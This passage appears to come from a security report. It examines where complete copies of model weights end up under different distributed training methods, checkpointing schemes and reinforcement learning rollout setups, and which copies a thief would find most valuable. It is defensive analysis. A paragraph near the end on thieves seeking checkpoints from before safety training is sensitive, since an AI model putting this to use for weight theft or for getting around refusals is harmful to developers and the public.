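The divided run kept more than 96% of the single-site speed. The chips achieved 51% of their theoretical peak in Chicago alone and 49% across the two sites. At that rate, a run that would take 100 days at one site would take about four days longer at two. Synchronous training computes the same average gradient wherever the chips are, so apart from rounding, the distance doesn't affect the quality of the model.

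NVIDIA got this result by sending as little as possible over the long link. The chips at each site first combined their gradients, leaving each chip with the site's total for one portion of the model. Chips responsible for the same portion in Chicago and Ashburn then exchanged totals, and each site distributed the results internally. The link therefore carried one combined gradient per site instead of one per replica. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing, which is possible because the backward pass starts at the last layer and produces the later layers' gradients first.

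NVIDIA didn't publish the number of replicas, but its method required at least one complete copy of the weights in each city, and each copy was 680 GB at 16 bits per weight. NVIDIA also kept a full copy of the optimizer state at each data center, divided among the chips there, because this reduced traffic on the long link between the sites. At the usual 14 bytes per weight, the complete training state at each site was about 4.8 TB. Someone who broke into either data center could have taken a usable model and everything needed to continue the run.

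A company promoting its own software has an incentive to choose favorable conditions, and 3,072 chips is few by current standards. Still, the loss was under 4%, so results could be a good deal worse and still be acceptable. Signal delay adds relatively little time to large runs because each step takes so long. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fiber network. The signal delay was 24 milliseconds, while each batch took about five seconds to process. Epoch AI estimated that combining the gradients would add at most 5% to the training time if the links had enough capacity.

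In Epoch AI's scenario, data parallelism would require each of the 23 sites to hold all 72 trillion of the model's weights. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would take up 144 TB per site. Even after removing every duplicate within each site, the developer would have to protect 23 complete copies.

The type of model may be a more serious obstacle than distance. Nemotron-4 340B is a dense model, so it uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model does less computing per token, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all its weights, so they send more data for the same amount of computing. When Li and colleagues trained a model with 128 experts over a connection cut to a sixteenth of its capacity, training was 49% faster with different layers on each side than with data parallelism. Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, so their developers have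 a reason to consider splitting the layers between sites, and that would change which sites hold a complete copy.

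## Do other ways of splitting a run leave fewer complete copies?

With pipeline parallelism between sites, each site trains only some of the model's layers, so there may be no complete copy of the weights at any site. Low-communication training, the other main alternative to synchronous data parallelism, gives every site a complete copy. It also works over much slower links, so developers can use more sites. Published tests of both methods used far smaller models than the 2-trillion-weight example.

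### Splitting the layers between sites

Suppose three sites each hold a third of the example model's layers, about 1.3 TB of weights per site. The developer splits each batch of text into small portions called microbatches. Chips at site 1 run a microbatch through their layers and send the output, known as activations, to site 2. Site 2 runs the activations through its layers and sends the result to site 3, which finishes the prediction and computes the loss. Meanwhile, site 1 starts on the next microbatch.

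In the backward pass, gradients travel from site 3 back to site 1. Let X₁ and X₂ be the activations that leave sites 1 and 2, w₂ the weights at site 2, and L the loss. Site 2 receives X₁ from site 1 and ∂L/∂X₂ from site 3. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂X₂ × ∂X₂/∂w₂

∂L/∂X₁ = ∂L/∂X₂ × ∂X₂/∂X₁

The optimizer at site 2 uses ∂L/∂w₂ to update the weights there, and the chips send ∂L/∂X₁ back to site 1. Site 2 can calculate both gradients without the weights at sites 1 and 3, so those weights never have to reach it.

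With FSDP across sites, every site receives the layers it doesn't store during each step. In a pipeline, a site never receives those layers, so an intruder who controlled every machine at one site for the whole run would still have only a third of the model.

The developer can also use data parallelism inside each site. With 90,000 chips and 1,000 chips per replica, each replica would have about 333 chips at each site. The run would still contain 90 complete copies in total, but each site would have 90 copies of the same third of the weights. Chips combine gradients only with chips that hold the same layers, all of which are at the same site.

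### CrossPipe and GeoPipe

In *CrossPipe*, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) compared ways of dividing a model between data centers and judged pipeline parallelism the most feasible. Splitting individual layers, or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, requires exchanging large amounts of data at every layer. Of the two remaining methods, data parallelism sends a gradient for every weight, while pipeline parallelism sends activations, whose size depends on the amount of text and the width of the layers.

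One exchange of gradients is about 24 times as large as one round of activations from all replicas for Llama 3's 405-billion-weight model, and about 182 times as large for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts. Each step includes many rounds of activations in both directions, so the totals per step are much closer than these ratios suggest, but the pipeline's traffic is spread over the whole step.

The main difficulty is idle time, which engineers call bubbles. In a common schedule, each chip alternates between forward and backward work, and can't start a new microbatch until the gradients for an earlier one return. If those gradients have to cross a slow link, the chip waits repeatedly throughout the step. Chen and colleagues wrote software that measures the delays and reorders the work to fill the gaps. With more memory, the chips can also start extra microbatches while they wait.

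The tests used one supercomputer, with artificial delays added to imitate links between two or four sites. On a model with layers the size of those in Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version, the new schedules cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with standard schedules that used the same memory. When the delay was long but bandwidth was adequate, doubling the batch size and the memory for activations restored training to roughly its speed without delays.

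In simulations of the 405-billion-weight model at two sites, the pipeline was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism when the link carried only 4 gigabytes per second. The advantage shrank as bandwidth rose, and was negligible above 1,024 gigabytes per second. The one-petabit network that Microsoft planned between its two Atlanta-area data centers would carry about 125,000 gigabytes per second. A company that can afford such links may therefore gain little speed from a pipeline, so its reason for choosing one would have to be security.

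In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 13 billion and 72 billion weights across real data centers in three regions, connected by 120 km of optical links. They used 64 Huawei Ascend chips, dividing the layers into eight groups and splitting each layer among eight chips. Together the chips held exactly one copy of the model, and no region had all of it. Starting more microbatches early cut the share of time lost to bubbles by up to 79%, but the average step became only about 9% faster because bubbles had taken up a small part of it.

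Dai and colleagues also suggest that a company renting chips could keep the input and output layers on its own premises, so that its training data never reaches the cloud provider. A developer with one hardened site could protect its weights in the same way, by keeping some layers there and training the rest elsewhere. A thief who stole everything from the other sites would still lack a working model.

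### How a site can end up with the missing layers

This protection is easy to lose. Each site can save its own layers locally, but if the developer gathers the saved layers in one storage system, the site that houses it has a complete copy. So does any site that collects the weights to convert them to another format or prepare them for the next stage of training.

A developer may also be tempted to copy all the layers to one site to test the partly trained model, because that would be simpler than running the tests across two sites. Measuring the loss on new text is easy in a two-site pipeline, which already does this in every forward pass. But many tests require the model to write long answers, which it produces one token at a time, and each token needs at least one round trip over the link. At the 21 milliseconds NVIDIA measured between Chicago and Ashburn, an answer of 100,000 tokens would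 spend 35 minutes waiting for the link. The developer could generate many answers at once to keep the chips busy, but each one would still take that long.

A pipeline also stops if any site fails, because the other sites don't have its layers. The developer could guard against this by giving each site a spare copy of its neighbor's layers. With three sites, each would then hold two-thirds of the model, and a thief would need to break into only two of them.

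Some mixtures of pipeline and data parallelism still put the whole model at every site. If half of the replicas have their early layers at site 1 and their late layers at site 2, and the other half do the reverse, each site holds all the layers. Engineers have designed "bidirectional" schedules of this kind to reduce idle time. Chen and colleagues excluded them because the sites would have to exchange gradients as well as activations. They are also a poor choice for security. To prevent this, the developer has to fix which layers each site may hold and apply that rule to every replica, backup and test.

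### DiLoCo's inner and outer loops

Low-communication training reduces how often sites exchange results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, call each group of chips that trains on its own a learner. With M learners, DiLoCo works as follows:

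1. All learners start with the same weights, θ.
2. In the inner loop, each learner m takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, without contacting the others. It ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. Each learner computes how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The learners average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. In the outer loop, a second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every learner adopts the new θ and returns to step 2.

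For example, three learners might start with a weight of 0.500 and finish the inner loop at 0.470, 0.440 and 0.500. The differences are 0.030, 0.060 and 0, which average 0.030. The simplest outer update subtracts this average, which gives 0.470, the mean of the three results. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from previous rounds. This produces better models than plain averaging.

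Exchanging results every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H but doesn't reduce the number of complete copies, because each learner needs all the weights and its own inner optimizer state to train alone. The copies differ slightly between exchanges, but each is a working model.

### What Decoupled DiLoCo adds

In the original DiLoCo, the learners wait for each other at every exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait by routing the exchange through a separate program, the synchronizer. Douillard and colleagues divided the weights into 24 fragments and exchanged one per step, so each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps. The synchronizer collects the current fragment from whichever learners are ready, merges the versions and applies the outer update. It then sends the updated fragment back, and each learner overwrites its old copy while training continues.

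The synchronizer keeps the global version of all the weights, plus the outer optimizer's state. It runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, and has one part for each learner. If a developer housed it at a separate site, that site would have a complete copy of the weights despite doing none of the training. Each learner also copies its latest weights into the ordinary memory of the computers that host its chips, ready to be sent. Guarding only the AI chips would therefore leave several complete copies unprotected.

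Fragments of the weights cross the link at every step, unlike in ordinary data parallelism, so anyone who could read the traffic for 24 steps would have a full set.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method over real distances with a 12-billion-weight model and eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data center. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that conventional training over the same distances was more than 20 times slower. In their research paper, Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

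Simulations with a 5-billion-weight model give a fairer estimate of the bandwidth saved. Across eight data centers with one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, or 0.84 if the learners compressed their updates to 4 bits per number.

The method also handles hardware failures better, which was its main purpose. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. Goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training steps, was 58% for data parallelism that could drop failed chips and carry on, and 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88% and 98%. When the researchers applied the simulated failures to real training of a 5-billion-weight model, both methods led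 to nearly the same average scores on text tests. The largest model in their quality comparisons had 9 billion weights, so the results don't establish that the method works equally well for frontier models.

### Low-communication training and the number of sites

These results make it practical to add sites that have spare chips but no fast link, which Douillard and colleagues call "scavenging". In one experiment with a 2-billion-weight model, they started with four learners and at times raised the number to 16, which cut training time by 38% for the same total computing. Each new learner first received a full set of weights and inner optimizer state from an existing one. If a developer did this with real sites, the places holding the weights would change during the run, depending on where chips were idle. Douillard presents the ability to use "any unused compute wherever it sits" as an advantage,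 but a developer trying to keep the weights at a few hardened sites would have reason to restrict which sites may join.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how far a developer could go in splitting a run into small sites to avoid regulation. He modeled sites with no more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, connected at 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home internet connection. In his model, 101 such sites could match the computing that went into GPT-4, with hardware costing about $91 million. Each site would hold a complete copy of a 160-billion-weight model.

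Using so many sites produces a worse model. After adjusting for the small model size that each site's memory allows, Rahman estimated that the result would match a centralized run with a little over a third of the computing. Douillard and colleagues found slightly lower quality with 16 learners than with eight, though they expected larger models and more training data to help. A developer free to build large sites would therefore prefer to use a few of them, although a slow network no longer rules out using dozens.

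A run can also combine pipelines with low-communication training. For still larger runs, Rahman modeled pairs of sites, with each site holding half of the layers. The pairs combined their results only occasionally. A thief would have to break into two sites to get a whole model, but could choose any site with the early layers and any with the late ones. In a run with 1,440 pairs, the thief would have 1,440 sites of each kind to choose from.

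### Training in which no participant has the whole model

A few startups use this combination to train models on strangers' computers. Pluralis Research wants participants to share the income from a model, which would be difficult if any of them could take the weights and leave. Its system, Agora, divides the layers into stages. Avraham and colleagues used it to train an 8.6-billion-weight model in seven stages, on 500 billion tokens, over 40 days. Volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. Each machine doing the computation held the weights for one stage, and the programs that passed activations between stages held no weights. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized system would have.

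Pluralis had the full weights, although Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Their statement was true of the typical volunteer. The company's own machines regularly saved every stage to cloud storage, where new participants could download the stage they needed. Pluralis, or an intruder with access to the saved stages, could therefore have assembled the model at any time. Only the company's machines averaged the weights of computers working on the same stage, and its dashboard for the run listed 92% of the computing power as its own.

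A volunteer might also collect the stages one by one, by leaving and rejoining under new names. As a defense, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that machines on either side of a boundary between stages apply random transformations to their weights at regular intervals. The changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but stages copied before and after a change no longer fit together. In tests on models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, this added 1.6% to training time. An attacker who combined mismatched stages and tried to repair the result with further training needed at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch.

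A frontier developer could use the same technique against a thief who broke into three sites months apart. It wouldn't stop a thief who had access to all three at once, or who found a checkpoint containing all the stages.

The largest model trained this way had 100 billion weights. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run by the startup Macrocosmos with 16 stages and three replicas, on 48 rented chips in five American data centers. Compressing the activations to a sixty-fourth of their size made ordinary internet connections fast enough. During the training phases, the run was about 65% as fast as it would have been with all the chips in one place. Renting the chips for one replica cost as little as $20 an hour.

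Orion-100B shows that the training system works, but its run was too short to show whether the system can produce a good model. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days to save money, having trained the model on 1.1 billion tokens, or about one for every 90 weights. Pluralis trained its 8.6-billion-weight model on about 58 tokens per weight. Pluralis's *What is Agora?* lists a later model with 13 billion weights, which the company trained on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, even the largest models from Pluralis and similar startups used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models.

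These projects also count participants, not data centers. One data center could house machines from several participants that together held every stage, even if no machine held more than one. A developer who wanted to keep any one data center from holding the complete model would have to control where each stage ran.

### Three laboratories that shared weights but not data

The United States' three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have tried the opposite, sharing a whole model to avoid sharing data. By December 2025, they had built a prototype with federated learning, a relative of DiLoCo designed for data that can't leave its owner. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, each laboratory trained the model on its own data, the software averaged the three sets of weights, and every laboratory received the result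 for the next round. The laboratories' executives signed a memorandum of understanding on how to manage data and transfer weights.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the team started from published models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 family, and combined the weights eight times per run. One test divided about 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers among the laboratories. Federated training of the 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours, while training it on all the papers at one laboratory took 45 hours. The federated run with 70 billion weights was still in progress.

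All three laboratories had complete copies of the weights, and Sandia's server needed enough memory to hold several copies at once in order to average them. The programs that exchanged the weights ran on login nodes, the shared machines through which researchers access a computing cluster. Login nodes are less secure places for secret weights than the chips that do the training, because they have many users and connect to the outside.

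The starting weights were already public, so the laboratories had less to lose from a leak than a frontier developer would. But weights can reveal some of the data they were trained on. Sandia Lab News reports that the researchers still want to ensure the model won't memorize or reproduce the laboratories' data. Until they can, the updated weights may need as much protection as the data that stayed at the laboratories.

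| Method | What each site holds | What crosses the link | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism between sites | Some of the layers | Activations and their gradients | 72 billion weights on 64 chips in three regions (Dai and colleagues) |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | A complete copy for every learner, and another at the synchronizer | Fragments of the weights at every step; a full training state when a learner joins | 12 billion weights in four US regions (Douillard and colleagues) |
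| Pipelines combined with occasional averaging | Some of the layers, if the developer controls where stages run | Activations, their gradients and, now and then, weights | 100 billion weights on 1.1 billion tokens (Cruz); 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (Avraham and colleagues) |
| Federated averaging | A complete copy, with several at the server | All the weights in every round | 8 billion weights at three laboratories, with 70 billion in progress (Carlson) |

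## Where do checkpoints go, and how long are they kept?

The weights on training chips disappear when a run ends or the power fails, but a stored checkpoint can last for years, possibly at a site that does no training. Developers replace most checkpoints within minutes or hours. The few they keep longer matter more for security because people copy them to central storage, test machines and backup regions.

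### Why runs save checkpoints

Hardware failures require the most frequent saves. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes 55 days of training on 480 chips for Solar Open, a model from the company Upstage. The training stopped abnormally 23 times and lost about an hour of work each time, on average. The standard guide to how often to save is the Young/Daly formula:

T = √(2δM)

where T is the best interval between saves, δ is how long a save takes, and M is the average time between failures. In the longest phase of the run, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came about every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved about every 2 hours and 15 minutes.

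Larger runs fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 100,000-GPU run at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes. If each save took 18 seconds, the formula would give an interval of about three minutes between checkpoints. But recovery from these failures requires only the newest complete checkpoint, so the developer can delete the previous one almost immediately.

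Errors can take longer to discover when a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Gemini* reports that Google expected this to affect training every week or two. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to seven machines, and some of the investigations took several days. If the corruption began before the latest checkpoint was saved, that checkpoint contains it too. A developer therefore needs some checkpoints that are at least several days old. These also let the developer undo a bad stretch of training, such as one in which the loss suddenly rose.

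Testing a partly trained model requires only its weights, but they may have to be copied to other machines. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports saving a 923 GB checkpoint for restarting the run and a separate 225 GB set of weights for testing and serving the model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model trained on a rented eight-chip machine. About every two hours, a program copied the newest checkpoint to a computer outside the rented machine, and the developers ran their tests on computers of the same type. They also archived a checkpoint every 10,000 steps and at the end of each stage. A frontier developer would use much larger machines, but testing could also spread copies of its weights to other computers.

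Some checkpoints are starting points for new work. Google made two versions of Gemini 1.0 from its pre-trained models, one for its chat apps and one for outside developers. A team may return to a starting point months later. Developers can also combine checkpoints. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the Ling 2.0 models, the largest of which has a trillion weights. Their developers averaged the weights of the 32 best checkpoints from the last stage of pre-training, so they had to keep at least that many. Developers also save checkpoints to pause a run when an urgent job needs room and to study how a model changes during training, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025).

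### From a neighbor's memory to another region

Fast storage tends to fail along with the chips, so large training systems keep checkpoints in several kinds of storage. Han and colleagues match each kind to the failures it survives. A checkpoint in a machine's own memory survives a software crash. One in a neighboring machine's memory survives the loss of the first machine, and one in remote storage survives a power failure that shuts down a whole rack.

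Copying a checkpoint to another machine's memory can be fast enough to do at every training step. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that these backups delayed each step by about 0.02 seconds in tests on 16,384 chips. ByteDance's system keeps backups in the memory and on the disks of other training machines, partly because its remote storage had caused many errors.

*Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) describes a similar system that Google sells to cloud customers. The system can back up each machine's data to a nearby machine and to a more distant one that is less likely to fail at the same time. If another replica already has identical data, it doesn't need to make a new copy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offers frequent saves to memory with occasional saves to permanent storage.

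These backups add no new sites if the machines are all on one campus, where the chips already hold the weights. But they put the weights in more places within the site, on disks that keep their contents when the power is off. The *FlashNext-RL* team accepted that it would lose its restart checkpoint if the cloud provider replaced the machine. The old machine's disks could still contain the weights, though, so a developer with secret weights would have to make sure someone erased or destroyed those disks.

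Old checkpoints accumulate in central storage. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* recommends backing up to cloud storage at intervals of at least 30 minutes. The system automatically deletes old checkpoints from the training machines but not from cloud storage, where they remain unless customers set up their own deletion rules.

Keeping a copy of a checkpoint in a second region protects against a fire or a long outage in the first. AI developers rarely disclose whether they do this. *Multi-tier checkpointing*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source training software MaxText, lists "global accessibility" as a purpose of the cloud backup. That doesn't necessarily mean the system stores a copy in each region. But being able to open a checkpoint from anywhere, though convenient for ordinary research, is a security risk when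 the weights are secret.

The table compares published systems and runs.

| System or run | How often it saves | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 100,000 chips (Salpekar and colleagues) | To storage every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes | Not published |
| ByteDance | To other training machines, at every step in tests | Not published |
| Google's system for cloud customers (Messer and Kakurin; Google Cloud) | To memory, in under 5 minutes at large scale; to cloud storage, every 30 minutes or more | Only recent checkpoints on the machines; everything in cloud storage until the customer deletes it |
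| Solar Open, 480 chips (*From Detection to Recovery*) | To shared storage, every 1.4 to 3.3 hours | Apparently most checkpoints |
| A reinforcement learning project (*What Broke & Why* (2026)) | To local disk, then to network storage | The last two checkpoints |

During the Solar Open training run, the team saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, or nearly 700 TB in total. Stored data grew by about 510 TB, mainly because of checkpoints.

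### How Google reduced its reliance on stored checkpoints

When training Gemini 1.0 in 2023, Google recovered from failures by copying an intact replica of the model instead of reloading a stored checkpoint. This raised goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 85% to 97%. In a 100-day run, that would cut the lost time from 15 days to three.

For Gemini 2.5, Google kept training on the remaining chips after a failure and also changed how it handled silent data corruption. *Gemini 2.5* reports that in earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find the faulty machine and then had to repeat many steps. The new system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the calculations chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, or about one fault per 6,700 training steps.

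Finding errors within minutes reduces the need for old checkpoints, but doesn't remove it. About 4.5% of the steps Google computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks to debug the model itself. Rolling back requires a saved state from the earlier point. Google hasn't published how far back it went or how many checkpoints it kept. Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 review of Google's training systems still lists saving and restoring checkpoints among the main ways of recovering from failures.

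### What 90 days of checkpoints would look like

Suppose the developer of the 2-trillion-weight example saves its 28 TB training state to central storage every hour for 90 days. If it deletes nothing, it ends up with 2,160 checkpoints totaling about 60 petabytes (60,000 TB), or about 27 times the total capacity of the storage system that the Solar Open team used. A developer will normally delete most of these checkpoints.

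A sample deletion rule in Google Cloud's documentation keeps 24 hourly checkpoints, seven daily, five weekly and all monthly ones. The table applies this rule to the example and counts each group separately, although some checkpoints would belong to more than one group. It also assumes the developer keeps one weights-only snapshot per day for testing and research.

| What the developer keeps on day 90 | Number | Size |
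|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints from the last day | 24 | 672 TB |
| Daily checkpoints from the last week | 7 | 196 TB |
| Weekly checkpoints from the last five weeks | 5 | 140 TB |
| Monthly checkpoints | 3 | 84 TB |
| Daily snapshots of the weights alone | 90 | 360 TB |
| Total | 129 | 1,452 TB |

This reduces the storage by almost 98%, but still leaves 129 sets of weights in one place. If the developer copies everything to a second region, there will be 258 sets across the two regions, or 137 if it copies only the eight weekly and monthly checkpoints. Copying fewer checkpoints saves bandwidth and disk space, but even one recent checkpoint in the second region gives a thief another place to attack.

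However, a backup region can be safer than a second training site because a backup can stay encrypted until someone needs it. This protection ends if staff at the backup site can obtain the keys, or if researchers start using the backup for tests.

### Does every training site need stored checkpoints?

With data parallelism, one site can store checkpoints for the whole run. In Meta's system, Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into 10 to 20 replicas, each within one data center building. Since the replicas have the same weights and optimizer state, only one needs to write them to storage. When a chip fails, its replica goes offline while the others continue. The replica then copies the current state from the memory of healthy machines, usually in less than one training step.

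The researchers tested recovery on 98,000 chips and found that a failure held up training for three minutes instead of ten. They calculated that this would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. The buildings were close together, so reseeding a distant site could take longer. In the example, sending 28 TB between sites at 100 gigabytes per second would take just under five minutes. At 10 gigabytes per second, it would take about 47 minutes, but the other sites could keep training.

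A surviving site can restore a failed one only if it has everything the failed site needs. If the sites split the optimizer state or the model's layers among them, some of the missing data may exist only in a stored checkpoint. Meta also keeps stored checkpoints for restarting the whole system. If a software error stopped every site at once, the sites without their own storage would have to load the checkpoint over the inter-site link, which would delay the restart but not prevent it.

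A training site has the weights throughout a run, even if no checkpoints are stored there, because its chips need them at every step. But without stored checkpoints, the site no longer has a copy once the developer clears the memory and any local disks after the run. A 90-day run then exposes the weights there for about 90 days instead of for years.

Training at two sites also doesn't necessarily put weights in more places than training at one. A developer that trains at one site and keeps a backup in another region already has weights at two sites. If it trains at both and stores the backup at one of them, the weights are still at two sites. But at the second site, the developer now has to protect working weights on thousands of chips, as well as or instead of an encrypted backup.

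### Which checkpoints would a thief want?

The final weights are normally the most valuable because they contain the results of all the training, which increasingly includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training on text. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google used more computing for reinforcement learning, which also taught the model to reason at length before answering. A thief with only the pre-trained weights would have to add those abilities through further training.

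A late checkpoint from pre-training can have most of the final model's knowledge. Ling-1T's developers compared versions trained with and without worked reasoning examples, which they added during about the last 3% of the pre-training text. The examples raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 67% to 83%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both versions scored about 86%. For the smallest Ling 2.0 model, the score on a harder mathematics contest rose from 2% to 44%. These results compare two versions of a model rather than earlier and later checkpoints of one run, but they suggest that a checkpoint from just before the last stage could match the final model in knowledge and be much worse at reasoning. A thief with enough chips and suitable data could then complete the training for a small fraction of its original cost.

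An early checkpoint saves a thief less training than a late one. In the 90-day example, a thief with the day-10 checkpoint would still need to do 80 days' worth of training to get the finished model, compared with five days' worth for the day-85 checkpoint. The early checkpoint is therefore valuable mainly to someone with many chips. But a checkpoint from halfway through a frontier run may already be useful for many tasks.

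A version from before safety training could appeal to a thief who wants help with something the final model refuses to do. Google filtered harmful content out of Gemini 1.0's pre-training data, for example, but checkpoints from that stage would lack the safety training that came later. A model that has had only pre-training is worse at following instructions, so the thief would have to train it further to make it useful. Someone with the final weights could instead train the model to stop refusing. The most attractive target for misuse would be a fully trained model without the safety training, if the developer made one for research or testing. That version needs at least as much protection as the released model, even if the developer considers it a temporary research file.

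## Does reinforcement learning send weights to more sites?

Reinforcement learning sends complete weights to more sites whenever a developer runs the model on chips at other sites. In this stage of training, which usually follows pre-training, the model learns from scores given to its own output. Some chips generate the output, and others update the weights. A developer can keep both groups at one site, but placing them at different sites is much easier than splitting pre-training between sites, and several companies have done it.

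### Trainers and rollouts

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming problems. Each answer is a rollout, which is output the model generates to be scored and learned from. Software scored correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0. The trainer, the group of chips that updates the weights, then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

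If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem were correct, the average score would be 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, each correct answer would count for +0.75 in the update and each incorrect one for −0.25. If all 16 answers had the same score, they would all count for zero, so Prime Intellect discarded such problems and generated more rollouts.

The rollouts should come from a recent version of the model, so the chips that generate them need new weights repeatedly. These chips don't update the model, so a rollout site in the 2-trillion-weight example would receive just the weights, but in a complete copy of 4 TB at 16 bits or 1 TB at 4 bits.

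*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts can account for more than 90% of training time. Prime Intellect used about 4.5 times as much computing power for rollouts as for updates. Federico Cassano, who led research on the coding company Cursor's Composer 2 model, thinks such ratios result from inefficient software. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he argued that rollouts should need only about a third as many chips as training. If he is right, better software will reduce the need to find chips at other sites. Cursor still spread its rollouts around the world, because very large clusters are hard to find.

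### Why rollouts are easier to move than pre-training

Rollout sites receive weights and send back text, which is much smaller. If all 4,096 answers in one of Prime Intellect's rounds were 10,000 tokens long, they would total about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token. The weights sent to the rollout sites were 62 gigabytes. Rollout sites don't need to communicate with each other, because each one works on its own problems.

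In synchronous pre-training, by contrast, each site in the example would have to send roughly 4 TB of 16-bit gradients at every step, or 800 GB per second if a step took five seconds. Composer 2's reinforcement learning steps took 5 to 15 minutes. Sending 4 TB every ten minutes requires about 7 GB per second, in one direction only.

Reinforcement learning can also continue despite delays, because the trainer can keep working on older rollouts while new weights are on their way to the other sites. In Jaghouar and colleagues' tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, training progressed just as well when the rollouts came from weights up to four steps old. In a synchronous pre-training run, by contrast, a site that fell four steps behind would hold up every other site.

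Suitable chips are often already available elsewhere. Running a model doesn't require one huge, tightly connected cluster, so developers can use smaller groups of chips, including those that serve customers during the day. Cursor generated some of Composer 2's rollouts on chips that normally ran its previous model, when few customers were using it. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning among the workloads it can allocate across its connected Fairwater sites.

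### One transfer, then local copies

ByteDance uses a system called TensorHub in production to deliver new weights to rollout machines. A central server tracks which machines have which version of the weights, but doesn't store any weights. When a machine needs the latest version, the server directs it to a nearby machine that has a copy, and it gets the weights directly from that machine. It can then supply other machines.

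If no machine in a data center has the new version of the weights yet, one replica, which Ye and colleagues call the seeding replica, fetches it over the slow link from another data center. The other replicas wait until it has finished and then copy the weights over their fast local network.

The researchers tested this with a model of 9 billion weights, using 16 trainer chips in one data center and 8 rollout chips in another. Each replica occupied two rollout chips, so the second data center held four complete copies of the weights. With the older software that ByteDance used for comparison, all four replicas fetched the weights over the link at once, and each chip was idle for 7.8 seconds per update. With TensorHub, the seeding replica's two chips were idle for 2.5 seconds and the other six for 0.45 seconds. A full training step took 60 seconds, down from 68.

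The seeding replica could also keep working while the new weights arrived in its computer's ordinary memory. This reduced its wait to 0.21 seconds but put one more temporary copy of the weights in the second data center.

The test was small, and Ye and colleagues don't give the distance between the data centers. The seeding replica received about 20 gigabytes in 2.5 seconds. At that rate, the 4 TB in the example would take more than eight minutes, though a larger site could shorten this by having many machines each receive a different part at the same time.

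TensorHub reduced the number of transfers between the data centers from four per update to one, but the second data center still ended up with four complete copies. A single transfer per site is easier to monitor, but any rollout machine can now supply weights to others, and machines can join and leave during the run. A developer with secret weights would need to verify each new machine before letting it download anything.

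### Rollouts in other countries and companies

Prime Intellect kept the trainer for INTELLECT-2 on machines it trusted and let volunteers around the world generate the rollouts. Sending the weights to all of them took 14 minutes on average. The weights passed through relay servers, which kept the last five versions, so the relays also held complete copies. The company checked that volunteers had used the right weights, but this check couldn't stop them from keeping a copy. Prime Intellect published the model, so it had nothing to lose from a leak. It trained the larger INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion weights, on a single cluster of 512 chips, according to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*.

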